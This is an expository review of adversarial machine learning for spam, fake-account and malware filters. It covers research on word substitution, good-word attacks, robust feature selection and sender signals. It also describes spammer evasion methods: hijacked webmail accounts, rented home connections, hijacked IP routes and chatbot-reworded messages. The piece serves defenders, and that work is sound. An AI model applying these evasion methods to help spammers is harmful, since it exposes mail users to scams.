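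The researchers inferred the cost of changing a behaviour from how strongly people responded to the reward. Write x for someone's normal behaviour, x* for the behaviour after the offer, β for the payment per unit and c for how costly the behaviour is to change. The model assumes that the cost grows with the square of the change, so the person chooses x* to

maximise βx* − ½c(x* − x)², which gives x* = x + β/c.

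The estimate of c was about 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. Offering one cent per item would therefore produce about 29 extra texts but only two extra calls. Receiving a call was harder to change than making one, with an estimate of 1.11. The estimate for average call length was over three million, which is not a believable cost. The method pushes estimates upwards to avoid overfitting, so the number probably means that participants barely changed their average call length.

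People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of this ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. These differences cause much of the loss in predictive accuracy. If everyone sent 29 extra texts, the model could subtract 29, but it can't correct for the extra texts when each person adds a different, unknown number.

Standard training chooses the weights that best predict the outcome from people's normal behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues instead chose the weights that best predict it from how they expected people to behave in response to those weights. In their income model, this shrank the weight on outgoing texts from −0.395 to −0.107 and dropped incoming texts altogether. The weight on outgoing calls, which are harder to change, fell only from 0.625 to 0.542.

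In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Some saw the formula and others saw only the goal. Revealing the formula worsened the performance of standard models by 23% and that of the adjusted models by 9.3%, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reported about 8% for the adjusted models. The adjustment appears to reduce accuracy only slightly on unmanipulated data, where Björkegren and colleagues expected a typical error in the payments of $3.74 for the adjusted models and $3.66 for the standard ones.

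They also used a simulation to show why retraining after each round of manipulation may not be enough. In their example, the most informative of three features was also the easiest to manipulate, and half the population could manipulate ten times as easily as the rest. A standard model's squared error was 0.25 in training and about 4,200 once people responded to it. With retraining, the model kept switching between high and low weights on the manipulated feature, and its error stayed above 1,000 in every round they list. The adjusted model's error was about 7. They chose these values to show a severe case, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary cases.

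The field experiment is better evidence, but its estimates don't carry over to spam or malware. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so even the standard model had little accuracy to lose. Participants each had one phone and could earn about $10 at most, whereas a spammer can automate a change and spread its cost over millions of messages. Since attackers won't enrol in a study, a defender could instead look at what aged domains and accounts sell for, or pay testers to evade the filter and record how long each change takes them.

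In the 2020 version, Björkegren and colleagues also point out that a feature can be worth using *because* people can change it, if the people the defender wants to accept can change it more easily than the people the defender wants to reject. For example, an honest newcomer might ask one established contact to vouch for a new email address, while a spammer with a thousand addresses would have to find someone to vouch for each of them.

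## Selecting the set: why fewer inputs are not always safer

Designers often drop features from a classifier to make it faster and less likely to learn chance patterns in its training data. A spam filter, for example, may start with tens of thousands of candidate words, most of which add little accuracy. Like a restriction to robust features, this ordinary feature selection shortens the list, but it ranks features by how well they predict the label and ignores who controls them. It may keep a word that any spammer can change, and it may drop a hard-to-fake signal because another feature already supplies the same information.

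The guarantee for restricted inputs gives little protection here, because the minimum effort needed for evasion stays low if even one easily changed feature remains in the set. The actual effort then depends on how many changes the attacker must make, and a smaller set can reduce that number.

### Swapping one word for another

Suppose a filter flags any message that contains a listed word, and the designer is considering "money" and "cash". Of 1,000 spam messages in the training data, 400 contain "money" and 20 contain "cash", and 18 of those 20 also contain "money". Listing both words catches 402 messages and listing only "money" catches 400, so a designer who wants a short list will drop "cash" and lose just 0.2 percentage points of detection. The spammers then write "cash" wherever they used to write "money". The short list now catches nothing, while the long list would still have caught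 all 402. Nothing in the training data showed this risk, because the spammers who wrote those messages had no reason to avoid "money".

*Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik) defines cross-substitution as using one feature in place of another to achieve essentially the same end. Spammers can use synonyms or replace an "o" with a zero. A malicious Unix script can copy a file with either "cp" or "cat", so a detector that checks for only one of them is easy to evade.

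Substitution also affects how the difficulty of an attack is measured. The usual cost function, from Lowd and Meek, adds up the changes to each feature, so replacing one listed word with another counts as two changes. Li and Vorobeychik group interchangeable features and assign no cost to swaps within a group. On a collection of Enron emails, this significantly reduced the estimated cost of evasion, and larger groups reduced it further. A defender who ignores substitutes will therefore overestimate how well a filter resists attack.

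To measure the effect of pruning, Li and Vorobeychik trained four kinds of classifier on the Enron emails, using between 5 and 1,000 of 3,000 features. They kept the features whose frequency differed most between spam and legitimate mail. Their simulated spammer could test only a few messages and gave up if even the best disguise changed the message too much. Without the spammer, each classifier's error was typically lowest at some number of features, and ordinary selection would stop there. With the spammer, the best number tended to be higher. When much of the mail was malicious, evasion could account for most of the error.

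Their simpler remedy is to merge each group of interchangeable features into one. In the example, a single feature could record whether the message contains "money", "cash" or "m0ney". The table shows how many of the 1,000 spam messages each version of the filter would catch.

| What the filter reads | Original spam | "money" becomes "cash" | "money" becomes "m0ney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "money" only | 400 | 0 | 0 |
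| "money" and "cash" separately | 402 | 402 | 20 |
| One merged feature | 402 | 402 | 402 |

The merged filter has as few features as the shortest list, so that list's weakness is not due to its length. Merging often gave significantly lower error than two versions of an earlier method designed for adversarial settings in tests with a simulated attacker on the Enron emails. It did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, another email collection, although even an ordinary classifier had fairly low error there. Merging covers only the substitutes that the defender thinks of. Misspellings are easier to list than every way of describing an offer, and the groups in the pruning experiments contained words that differed by at most two letters.

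Li and Vorobeychik also propose a more general method that treats classification as a game. The defender first chooses the feature weights, and each simulated spammer then responds with the easiest disguise they can find within their effort limit. The method adds these disguises to the training problem, recalculates the weights and repeats until the spammers find nothing new. A penalty on large weights pushes those of unneeded features to zero, so the method selects features as it trains. It had much lower error than the alternatives on all three datasets. When the spammers could test more messages, the method kept more features.

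### Keeping the wrong features

Removing features can make a classifier easier to evade, as an experiment with a neural network for detecting Android malware shows. The network used 545,333 Drebin features, and an attack that could add up to 20 entries to an app's manifest got about 62% of previously detected malware past it. Retraining the network on manifest features alone removed more than half of its inputs and raised the attack's success rate to as much as 99%. The attack could change the features that remained but not the removed ones, which were read from the app's code.

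Other cuts made without regard to the attacker also tended to weaken the network, including dropping the largest groups of features, such as network addresses, most of which appear in only one app. Removing only the rarest features lowered the attack success rate by about 8% in one case, but it did not help consistently across versions of the network.

### Selecting features against a simulated attacker

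Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, a paper that first appeared in 2016, include the attacker in the selection itself. Write θ for a list of ones and zeros that marks which features are in the set. To choose m features, they

maximise G(θ) + λS(θ).

G is the classifier's accuracy on unmanipulated data. S is the smallest number of changes that gets a malicious object past the classifier, averaged over all malicious objects. The constant λ determines how much security counts relative to accuracy.

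There are too many possible sets to test them all, so the method builds the set one feature at a time. It starts with no features. For each candidate, it trains a classifier on the current set plus that candidate, measures accuracy on data held back from training, and simulates attacks to estimate S. It then adds the candidate with the highest combined score and repeats until the set has m features. A backward version starts with every feature and removes one at a time.

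At each step, the method divides λ by the largest S among the candidates, which keeps the security term from growing with the size of the set. Suppose λ is 0.5, one candidate gives 95% accuracy and forces the attacker to make four changes, and another gives 94% and forces five. The adjusted λ is 0.1, so the first candidate scores 0.95 + 0.4 = 1.35 and the second scores 0.94 + 0.5 = 1.44. The method therefore chooses the second candidate, although ordinary selection would choose the first.

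Zhang and colleagues tested the method on TREC 2007, a public collection of about 75,000 emails. They extracted more than 20,000 words from the earliest 5,000 messages and kept the 500 most informative to make the computation manageable. They compared their method with ordinary forward selection, using a linear classifier and a false-positive rate of 1%. They chose a λ of 0.5 from three values, accepting a loss of at most one percentage point in clean detection.

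Without attacks, the two methods showed no statistically significant difference in detection. When the attacker could change up to 20 words per message, the new method always detected significantly more spam, but the filter was still not secure. An attacker who knew which words the filter used, but could not see the filter itself and had to train a substitute on 500 other emails, could evade it almost every time by changing about 20 words. Both methods also started with the same 500 words, chosen from 20,000 by an ordinary test of how informative they were, so the list may already have favoured the attacker.

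The second test used malicious PDFs and counts of 114 keywords that each mark a type of object in the file. Removing an object can corrupt a PDF, but adding one is easy, so the simulated attacker could only raise the counts. The new method again did better in most cases. But the results varied a lot between runs, and few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier.

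In the PDF test, the method gained security mainly by choosing keywords that are more common in malicious files. Someone who can only add keywords can't reduce those counts to the level of a harmless file. As a shortcut, Zhang and colleagues suggest preferring features whose values are low in harmless files when attackers can only raise values. They did not test this rule, but a defender could apply it without training or attacking a classifier. Gimenez and colleagues rely on the same asymmetry when they pair features that are hard to lower with a monotone classifier.

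### Counting changes is not the same as pricing them

In both tests, S counted changes to feature values and ignored how hard each change was, so it can rank two sets in the wrong order. In the earlier example of a filter that adds up points, the spammer can evade the full version with two changes, by getting an account with an honest history and disguising one spammy item. Evading the version that uses only the sender's history takes one change. By this count the full filter is twice as hard to evade, but the easiest way past it takes 9 units of effort, compared with 200 for the restricted one.

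The count also does not account for substitution. If a message contains "money", removing that word counts as one change whether or not the filter also lists "cash". The selection method therefore assigns no security benefit to listing "cash", although leaving it out gives the spammer a ready replacement for "money".

A defender can correct both problems while keeping the method. Merging interchangeable words before selection deals with known substitutes. The formulation also allows other measures of distance between the original object and the changed one, so the defender can weight each change by how hard it would be for the attacker to make.

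### Spreading the weight over many features

Another approach is to keep many features and prevent the classifier from depending heavily on any one of them. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, applied this idea to an Android malware detector that uses Drebin's features. Their classifier is linear, so if an attacker changes K of its yes-or-no features, turning x into x′, the score f falls by at most K times the largest weight:

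f(x) − f(x′) ≤ K · max|wⱼ|.

The size of the largest weight therefore sets a minimum number of changes the attacker must make. If an app scores 5 points above the threshold and no weight exceeds 0.5 in size, the attacker must change more than ten features. Demontis and colleagues put upper and lower limits on the weights during training, which forces the classifier to use more features, including redundant ones. They describe this as a trade-off between security and sparsity, which means relying on only a few features.

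The experiment used about 121,000 harmless apps and 5,600 malicious ones to train and test the detector. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an attacker with full knowledge of the ordinary classifier could lower its detection rate to 60% by changing two features. The attacker needed 15 changes to do the same to the classifier with limited weights. The largest weight averaged 0.5 in the limited version and 2.5 in the ordinary one. Limiting the weights lowered detection only slightly when there was no attack.

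Demontis and colleagues also tried a version that used only manifest features, reasoning that an attacker can't remove these without breaking the app. When there was no attack, it detected significantly less malware than the other versions. An attacker can also still add manifest entries, as the attack on the neural network showed.

Spreading the weight stops working when the attacker can change enough features. In one attack, Demontis and colleagues made malicious apps resemble harmless ones feature by feature. After many changes, the two kinds had almost the same distribution of feature values, so no classifier using those features could have separated them well. They blame this weakness on the choice of features, not the way the classifier learns. Pierazzi and colleagues later evaded the same hardened classifier.

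### Why even weights can be misleading

Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how even a linear classifier's weights are and how hard it is to evade. They trained 200 linear classifiers on 200 samples each, then compared the average number of changes needed to evade each one with its score on an existing measure of evenness. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when all the weights have the same size. The result suggests that a defender cannot skip the simulated attacks and measure evenness instead.

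They suggest that evenness fails as a measure because it uses no information about the data apart from the weights. By the formula above, the number of changes needed to evade a filter also depends on how far above the threshold malicious objects score. Suppose a filter has perfectly even weights, all of size 0.5, and the spam scores 1 point above the threshold. Three changes are enough to evade it. Evasion takes at least six changes in a filter with uneven weights, where a few have size 2 and the rest are smaller, if the spam scores 10 points above the threshold.

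This result doesn't contradict the Android experiment. Demontis and colleagues limited the weights, used simulated attacks to choose the limits, and then measured detection under attack. The 200 classifiers had no such limits, and their weights may have varied too little in evenness for a correlation to show. A defender can reasonably limit weights to harden a classifier, but should not treat evenly distributed weights as evidence that it is secure.

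### The claim that smaller sets are safer

Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, say their experiments disprove the idea that ordinary feature selection weakens a classifier. They used logistic regression, a linear method, with a penalty that pushes the weights of less useful features to zero, and then found the smallest change that fooled each classifier.

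The disagreement comes mostly from different measures of security. Bao and colleagues think it is unfair to compare the total change needed when classifiers have different numbers of features, so they divide the total by the number of features. Suppose an attacker has to change 6 of 100 yes-or-no features to evade one classifier and 2 of 10 to evade another. The shares are 6% and 20%, so the classifier with fewer features looks more than three times as secure, although evading it takes a third as many changes.

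The same reversal occurs in their results for a classifier that tells handwritten sevens from nines. Fooling the version that used all 784 pixels took about three times as much total change as fooling the version that used 10. After the adjustment, the 10-pixel version came out four times as secure. These figures are hard to reconcile, because dividing by the number of pixels should make it about 26 times as secure, but the adjusted result favours the smaller set whether the factor is four or 26.

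A spammer's effort depends on how many words need changing, so the unadjusted number better indicates how hard a spam filter is to evade. The relative measure is more useful if the defender also looks for inputs with unusual combinations of values. Bao and colleagues found that manipulated inputs were statistically more different from genuine ones when the classifier used fewer features. This helps only if the defender runs a detector for such differences, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can bypass many of these detectors by targeting them directly.

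Fewer features can also help when the attacker must keep every individual change small. For example, if people must not notice the noise added to a picture, the relevant measure is the largest change to any pixel, which needs no adjustment for the number of features. In the digit experiment, this change was ten times as great for the 10-pixel classifier as for the full one. The limit on individual changes doesn't apply to word substitutions, such as replacing "money" with "cash".

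Bao and colleagues expect the removed features to be of little use to an attacker if the training data is reasonable, because selection removes only irrelevant or redundant ones. But a redundant feature can still be useful to an attacker. "Cash" was redundant in the training data because it appeared in nearly the same messages as "money", and an attacker could substitute it for "money" because the two words meant nearly the same thing.

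### A rule for choosing the set

A defender should remove features because the attacker can easily change them in the direction that helps evasion, not merely because they add little accuracy. The defender can rely on the higher minimum effort that evasion requires only after removing all such features and any others that depend on them. Redundancy among the remaining hard-to-fake features is useful because an attacker may have to fake several of them if no single one decides the verdict.

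Sometimes the remaining set detects too little, and the defender has to keep some features that the attacker can easily change. The defender should then merge the interchangeable ones and limit the weights of the rest. Features that the attack needs, such as the conserved ones in Tong and colleagues' PDFs, are worth keeping even if they add little accuracy on the training data. As future work, Bao and colleagues suggest removing only features that indicate harmless behaviour, since the attacker wants to be classified as harmless. In a spam filter, that would make padding with good words useless, but it wouldn't stop misspellings and could lead the filter to flag more legitimate mail.

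To compare the candidate sets, the defender should train a classifier on each one, set them all to the same false-positive rate, and find the evasion that takes the attacker the least effort against each. An attack designed for one set may miss an easier way to evade a classifier trained on another, so each set needs its own attack.

This comparison takes a lot of computing. Choosing 100 of 500 words one at a time means evaluating 45,050 candidate sets. With five rounds of training and testing for each, as in the TREC experiment, the defender has to train and attack more than 225,000 classifiers. Zhang and colleagues point out that selection often happens before deployment, when speed matters less, but a defender who reselects features whenever attackers change tactics has to repeat the computation each time. Their simulated attack also needs a classifier whose score changes smoothly with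 the features, which excludes decision trees. Choosing one feature at a time can miss features that are useful only in combination.

The comparison also depends on how accurately the defender estimates the difficulty of each change for the attacker. If the defender overlooks an easy substitute or a new tool, the method may select a set that is easy to evade. If every available feature is easy to change, selecting among them can't solve the problem, and the defender needs to find other signals.

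## Spam: from the words of a message to the way it is sent

A spammer writes every word of a message but not the records that other computers make as it travels, such as the receiving server's record of the network address that connected to it. Spam filtering is therefore a good test of whether a defender can replace easily changed inputs with ones that the attacker can't easily control. In the 2000s, researchers measured how little a spammer had to change a message to defeat a filter that relied on words, and began to look for inputs that were harder to control.

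### Getting past a filter with good words

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, counted how many innocent words a spammer must add to a message to get it delivered. They attacked two kinds of filter. A naive Bayes filter compares how often each word w occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and adds up the logarithms of the ratios:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(w | spam) / P(w | legitimate)].

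The logarithm is negative for a word that is more common in legitimate mail, so the word lowers the score. The other filter used logistic regression, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible. Both learned from 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and Lowd and Meek tested them on 10,000 later ones. They set the false-positive rate at 10%, which is high, although users' labelling mistakes account for some of it. At that rate, logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

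A spammer who can't test messages has to guess which words will make them look legitimate. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already doing it. Common English words worked, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them to get half of the blocked spam through. The best guesses were words that are much more frequent in ordinary writing than in spam. With such words, it took 112 from news articles to get the same result against naive Bayes, and 149 from online discussion groups against logistic regression. But it took 735 words from the news list against logistic regression and 257 from the discussion-group list against naive Bayes, so a spammer who doesn't know which filter is in use can't be sure of choosing the right list.

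A spammer with an account behind the filter can send test messages to it. Lowd and Meek's method starts with one legitimate message and one spam message, and changes the legitimate message into the spam one word at a time until the filter only just blocks it. The spammer then adds each dictionary word in turn to this barely blocked message, and any word that gets it delivered is a good word. A longer version of the search also finds the strongest good words. The table shows how many words each attack needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

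| Attack | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, without tests | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The filter that was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail was easier to defeat once the spammer could test messages against it. Adding its strongest good word supplied 63% of the change needed to deliver a typical blocked message, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Training it to use smaller weights raised the number of words needed by 60% to 100%, but it was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek think a spammer who wants to deliver ten million messages could reasonably run 100,000 tests, but that even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

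Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, which was frequent retraining. When the spammer could add up to 100 words per message, naive Bayes blocked 63% or 87% less spam than before, depending on the word list, and logistic regression blocked almost none. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much as they originally had. However, the spammer does not appear to have searched for new words after the retraining. The experiment therefore shows that retraining makes an old word list useless, but Lowd and Meek only assume, and hope, that a defender can retrain faster than a spammer can find another list.

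Some words are harder for a spammer to choose than others. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposal to trust a word only if an attacker is unlikely to guess whether it belongs to a particular person's vocabulary. Common words would count as neutral, while the name of a colleague or a project could still mark a message as legitimate. This would make part of the text a fairly robust feature, as long as the spammer hasn't read the person's mail. But it requires a separate filter for each person. Lowd and Meek trained one filter for everybody because individual Hotmail users had labelled too few messages.

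### Where the message comes from

Ramachandran and Feamster (2006), in *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, argued that a spammer can change the content of a message far more easily than the internet provider, the range of IP addresses or the botnet (a group of infected computers under one person's control) that sends it. They registered a domain with no real users, so that everything sent to it was spam, and collected more than ten million messages from August 2004 to January 2006. They based their analysis on properties that the sender can't forge, such as the IP address that connected to their server.

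Most of the spam came from a few regions of the internet's address space. But about three quarters of the bots were active only once, for less than two minutes, and most sent the domain fewer than 100 messages in 18 months. Blacklisting a single address does little good if that computer never sends spam again, but a filter can still treat the surrounding range of addresses as suspicious. The evidence comes from one domain, and Ramachandran and Feamster warn that it may not represent spam across the internet.

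In *Detecting Spammers with SNARE* (2009), Hao, Syed and colleagues built a classifier that uses signals of this kind to score a sender without reading the words of the message. SNARE has 13 features. A server can work out five of them as soon as the first packet arrives, using records about other senders. The rest are the number of recipients, the length of the message, and averages and variation over the sender's previous 24 hours. The data came from the security company McAfee, whose logs for two weeks in 2007 recorded about 25 million messages a day. The table lists the main signals and why Hao and colleagues thought they would be hard for spammers to change.

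| Signal | Difference they found | Cost to the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Network operator | 20 operators hosted 42% of the addresses that sent spam | Moving servers or bots to another network |
| Other senders at nearby addresses | Spam came from more crowded neighbourhoods | Using fewer bots in each network, or coordinating their targets |
| Distance from sender to recipient | 90% of legitimate messages travelled 2,500 miles or less, against 28% of spam | Limiting each bot to recipients nearby |
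| Open ports used by mail servers | 90% of spamming addresses had none open, against 55% of legitimate ones | Gaining full control of the infected computer |
| Time of day | Legitimate mail followed working hours, and spam followed the hours when computers were on | Sending less in the afternoon and evening |
| Message length | Spam was mostly short and varied little | Varying the text, which is easy |

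Hao and colleagues fixed SNARE's detection rate at 70%, roughly what blacklists achieved, and compared its false-positive rates with different sets of features. SNARE wrongly flagged 0.76% of legitimate messages using only the network operator, 0.44% using the five first-packet signals together, and 0.20% using all 13 features. About 95% of the mail was spam, so among a million messages the full version would catch 665,000 of the 950,000 spam messages and wrongly flag 100 of the 50,000 legitimate ones. Because it would miss the other 285,000 spam messages, Hao and colleagues propose it as a first stage before filters that read the content.

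SNARE was much worse at judging addresses that had not appeared in its training data. Keeping detection at 70% for these addresses raised the false-positive rate to 5.2%, 26 times the overall rate.

All these results measure clean performance, since Hao and colleagues did not simulate a spammer who knew about SNARE. They acknowledge that a spammer can evade every feature to some degree, but expect that changing all of them would make a botnet less effective. However, a spammer only has to change enough features to get below the threshold. Average message length and the variation in length, the second and fourth most important of the 13 features, are easy to change. Hao and colleagues call the most important feature, the network operator, robust because moving a botnet is hard, yet they also say that a spammer can easily forge which operator an address belongs to by announcing a false route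 to it. Another weakness is that the labels came from McAfee's own scores, and the tests used only messages that McAfee was certain about, which probably made the task easier.

Information about neighbouring IP addresses can help identify spam even when it can't replace other filters. *Mitigating Spam Using Spatio-Temporal Reputation* describes a system that groups IP addresses by how internet authorities assign them and scores each group on its past behaviour. The system caught up to half of the spam that blacklists missed, and combined with blacklists it identified 93% of spam on average.

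### How the sending program speaks

Mail programs deliver messages by exchanging short commands and replies with the receiving server, using a protocol called SMTP. Servers tolerate small deviations from the protocol, so programs differ in the commands they send and how they format them. After greeting the server, Outlook Express names the sender straight away, whereas Bagle, a program that sends spam from infected computers, first issues a reset command. Outlook Express also puts a space before the sender's address, which Bagle omits. Stringhini, Egele and colleagues (2012), in *B@bel*, call a set of such differences a dialect.

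Their system, also called B@bel, learns each dialect as a map of which command a program sends after each reply. They ran 13 legitimate mail programs and 91 malware samples, and found that no malware sample shared a dialect with a legitimate program. To filter mail, B@bel follows a conversation and rules out every dialect that doesn't fit. If only malware dialects remain, or if no dialect fits, it classifies the message as spam, which it can do before the sender transmits any of the content.

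Stringhini and colleagues tested B@bel on 621,919 messages that reached their university department over 40 days. It flagged 260,074 as spam and accepted 218,675. It could not classify the other 143,170, because either a legitimate program or a bot might have sent them. Blacklists, content filters and checks on the sender's domain confirmed 99.3% of the spam verdicts. But other filters identified 71,342 of the accepted messages as spam, and Stringhini and colleagues reported that B@bel missed 21% of spam. That figure appears to leave out the unclassified messages.

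The 99.3% is B@bel's precision, the share of flagged messages that were spam, so it isn't comparable with SNARE's false-positive rate. B@bel flagged 2,074 messages that no other method confirmed as spam. If all of them were legitimate, it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the legitimate mail it classified, seven times SNARE's rate. The true figure may be lower, since some of those messages were probably spam that the other filters missed. Adding B@bel to the department's blacklist and content filters raised the number of blocked messages by 3.9%.

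A bot's author can remove the difference by copying a legitimate mail program, many of which have public source code. Stringhini and colleagues expected this to slow spammers down, because Bagle could send a message to a local server every 20 milliseconds, while a standard Windows mail library took 200. But they concede that a bot could send many messages in parallel. The bot's author also has to copy the program's behavior only once for a whole botnet, and the extra computing time comes from other people's machines. A dialect is therefore easier to fake than a location. It is still useful against spammers who haven't disguised theirs, and B@bel's results suggest that many hadn't in 2012.

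### Proving which domain sent a message

The sender's address shown in an email is just text, so a spammer can type a bank's name there and benefit from the bank's reputation. This makes a sender's reputation an unreliable input unless the receiving server can check who sent the email, which three standards now let it do.

- SPF (sender policy framework) lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send mail for it. The receiving server compares the connecting address with the list.
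- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature to the message. The receiving server checks it with a key that the domain publishes, which shows that the domain signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since.
- DMARC (domain-based message authentication, reporting and conformance) connects these checks to the address that the reader sees. The visible domain must match one that passed SPF or DKIM, and the owner can publish instructions for handling messages that fail.

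Together, the three checks can verify that a message was sent with the authority of the domain it appears to come from, but not that its contents are honest. A spammer who can't impersonate "bank.example" can register "bank-support.example", publish the right records for it and pass all three.

The large mail providers now require bulk senders to pass these checks. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* states that since February 2024 anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts must authenticate them, and that Gmail began enforcing the rules more strictly in November 2025, including by rejecting messages. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* sets a similar threshold for Outlook.com from May 2025 and requires all three standards. Proofpoint, an email security company, notes that senders can comply with the weakest DMARC setting, under which the domain's owner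 requests no action against messages that fail.

Google had already begun requiring some form of authentication before the 2024 rules. Its *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75%. For the later rules, Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google figures of a 65% reduction and 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. Valimail sells authentication services and took the numbers from a Forbes report.

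These figures measure compliance, not fraud. The number of unauthenticated messages falls when a forger gives up, but also when an honest business or a spammer publishes authentication records. Google says the earlier requirement helped it block billions of malicious messages more precisely, which is plausible, but the percentages don't show how much spam stopped. The main benefit for a classifier is indirect. Once the server has verified a domain, it can attach a history to that domain, so a spammer has to earn or steal a good history instead of typing someone else's name.

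### Borrowing a good sender

Spammers can defeat sender-based signals without faking them if they send through someone whose signals are already good. Different ways of doing this exploit different assumptions.

Hijacked accounts break the assumption that a sender's identity belongs to one person. When a spammer takes over a webmail account, the message comes from the provider's real servers, in the provider's real dialect, and passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC because the domain did send it. If the recipient knows the account's owner, their past correspondence also makes the message look legitimate. By 2009, large mail providers had told Hao and colleagues that bots sending from web-based accounts were among the biggest emerging threats, and Hao and colleagues listed such addresses, which send both spam and legitimate mail, as a limitation of SNARE. B@bel has the same limitation. The 71,342 spam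 messages it accepted came from 7,041 addresses. Nearly half of these responded as known mail server programs when Stringhini and colleagues connected to them, and many of the others had names containing words such as "smtp" or "mail". B@bel had usually identified the sending program correctly, but the spam had been sent through a genuine mail server.

Spammers can exploit the assumption that they and honest people use different networks by sending through a reputable service. Hao and colleagues found that on one day, ten network operators accounted for 43% of SNARE's false positives, because those networks carried both kinds of mail. Exempting the 50 operators with the most errors lowered the false-positive rate from 0.20% to 0.14%, but SNARE could then no longer catch the spam they carried, about 11% of the total. The recipient's server can't easily resolve this because it can identify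 only the service, not the customer who sent the message. The service has records of which customer sent what, how long the customer has been there and how many people complained, so it now holds the most useful signals.

Spammers can also use other people's connections, which exploits the assumption that an address shows who is behind it. Ramachandran and Feamster describe an early version from the dial-up era. The spammer obtained a pool of dial-up addresses, sent mail over a fast connection as if it came from them, and received the replies through the dial-up line. If the fast connection's provider objected, the spammer didn't have to change addresses. A spammer who rents access to home connections today gets a similar benefit. A system like SNARE would still treat mail delivered directly from a home address as suspicious, because home computers rarely run mail servers. The rented connection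 is more useful for logging in to a hijacked webmail account. The login then comes from an ordinary household's connection, perhaps in the account owner's own city, and the recipient sees only the webmail provider's address.

A few spammers went further and took over the addresses themselves. Networks tell each other which addresses they can deliver to, and Ramachandran and Feamster found spammers announcing routes to address ranges that belonged to someone else, sending spam from them and withdrawing the routes soon afterwards. Some of these ranges contained millions of addresses, so the spammer rarely needed to reuse one. About 80% of other spammers' messages came from an address on at least one blacklist, but these senders were listed much less often. The connecting address was genuine in that replies reached the spammer, but it didn't identify the owner.

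In each case the original signal may still be as hard to forge as its designers thought, but spammers find it cheaper to get a genuine one through a hijacked account or a rented connection. The price of that account or connection is therefore a better estimate of the signal's strength than the difficulty of forging it.

### Accounts on social platforms

Detecting fake accounts on a social platform involves the same choice of inputs. The person who runs an account writes its name, profile and posts, and can change them in minutes. That person can also inflate the number of followers, even though it normally depends on other people's decisions. Someone with 1,000 fake accounts can have them all follow each other, which gives each one 999 followers with almost no effort.

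A classifier can instead use properties of the accounts at the other end of those connections, such as their age and how many older accounts are connected to them. The 1,000 fake accounts would still look new and isolated from everyone else unless their owner persuaded many established users to connect or waited for years. This approach has an advantage over sender reputation in email because a platform has data on all the connections among its accounts, while a single receiving server has data on only a small part of a sender's relationships.

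Judging an account by its connections has familiar weaknesses, however. A hijacked account has real, long-standing friends, and a new user who joins before any of their friends looks much like a fake. Some established users also accept requests from anyone, so the number of them connected to an account is less informative than how selective they usually are.

### Does the wording still help?

Lowd and Meek considered detecting good-word attacks by looking for lists of unrelated words, but rejected the idea because a spammer could hide the words in plausible text, either by copying paragraphs from the web or, more ambitiously, by using a language model to write sentences around the words. That took some effort in 2005, but anyone can now do it with an ordinary chatbot. A chatbot can also reword an offer for every recipient, a much larger change than the single-word swaps of cross-substitution,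 and remove the spelling mistakes that once gave many scams away.

Defenders can use language models too. According to 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024), Google trained one on phishing, malware and spam, and it helps Gmail block 20% more spam. Gmail users also received 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier, which Google attributes to its newer protections as a whole. If the model's gain comes from reading messages, then in 2024 their content still contained information that older filters missed.

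This evidence is indirect. Google reported the figures itself, without a false-positive rate, and the drop in scams may partly reflect the sender rules that took effect the same year. The figures also don't separate machine-written spam from the rest. A filter's overall gain could come entirely from catching more spam that people wrote or copied, even if fluent machine-written messages got through more often. A direct test would have to compare detection of the two kinds of message at the same false-positive rate, using only their text.

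A scam has to ask the recipient for a payment, a password or a click, however the spammer words it. This makes the request a conserved feature in the sense that Tong and colleagues use for malicious PDFs. Like those features, it also appears in honest examples, since banks and employers send messages that ask for payments and clicks. A request for money is weak evidence of spam by itself. It becomes much stronger when the message comes from a domain the recipient has never dealt with, or when an old contact suddenly asks for money over an unfamiliar connection. In the second case, a filter that relied only on the sender's history would have let the message through.

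## Malware files: choosing inputs without running the program

A scanner can check a program by reading the file or by running it. Reading is faster, needs less equipment and can't infect the machine, so scanners commonly start with static features, which are those read from the file. A classifier trained on these features can also catch new malware, which older scanners miss because they compare each file with a list of known threats. But almost everything in a program file comes from whoever built it, whereas an email also carries records added by the computers that relayed it. The defender therefore has to look for features that the attacker wrote but can't easily change in a way that helps the malware avoid detection.

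### Evading a scanner by adding to the file

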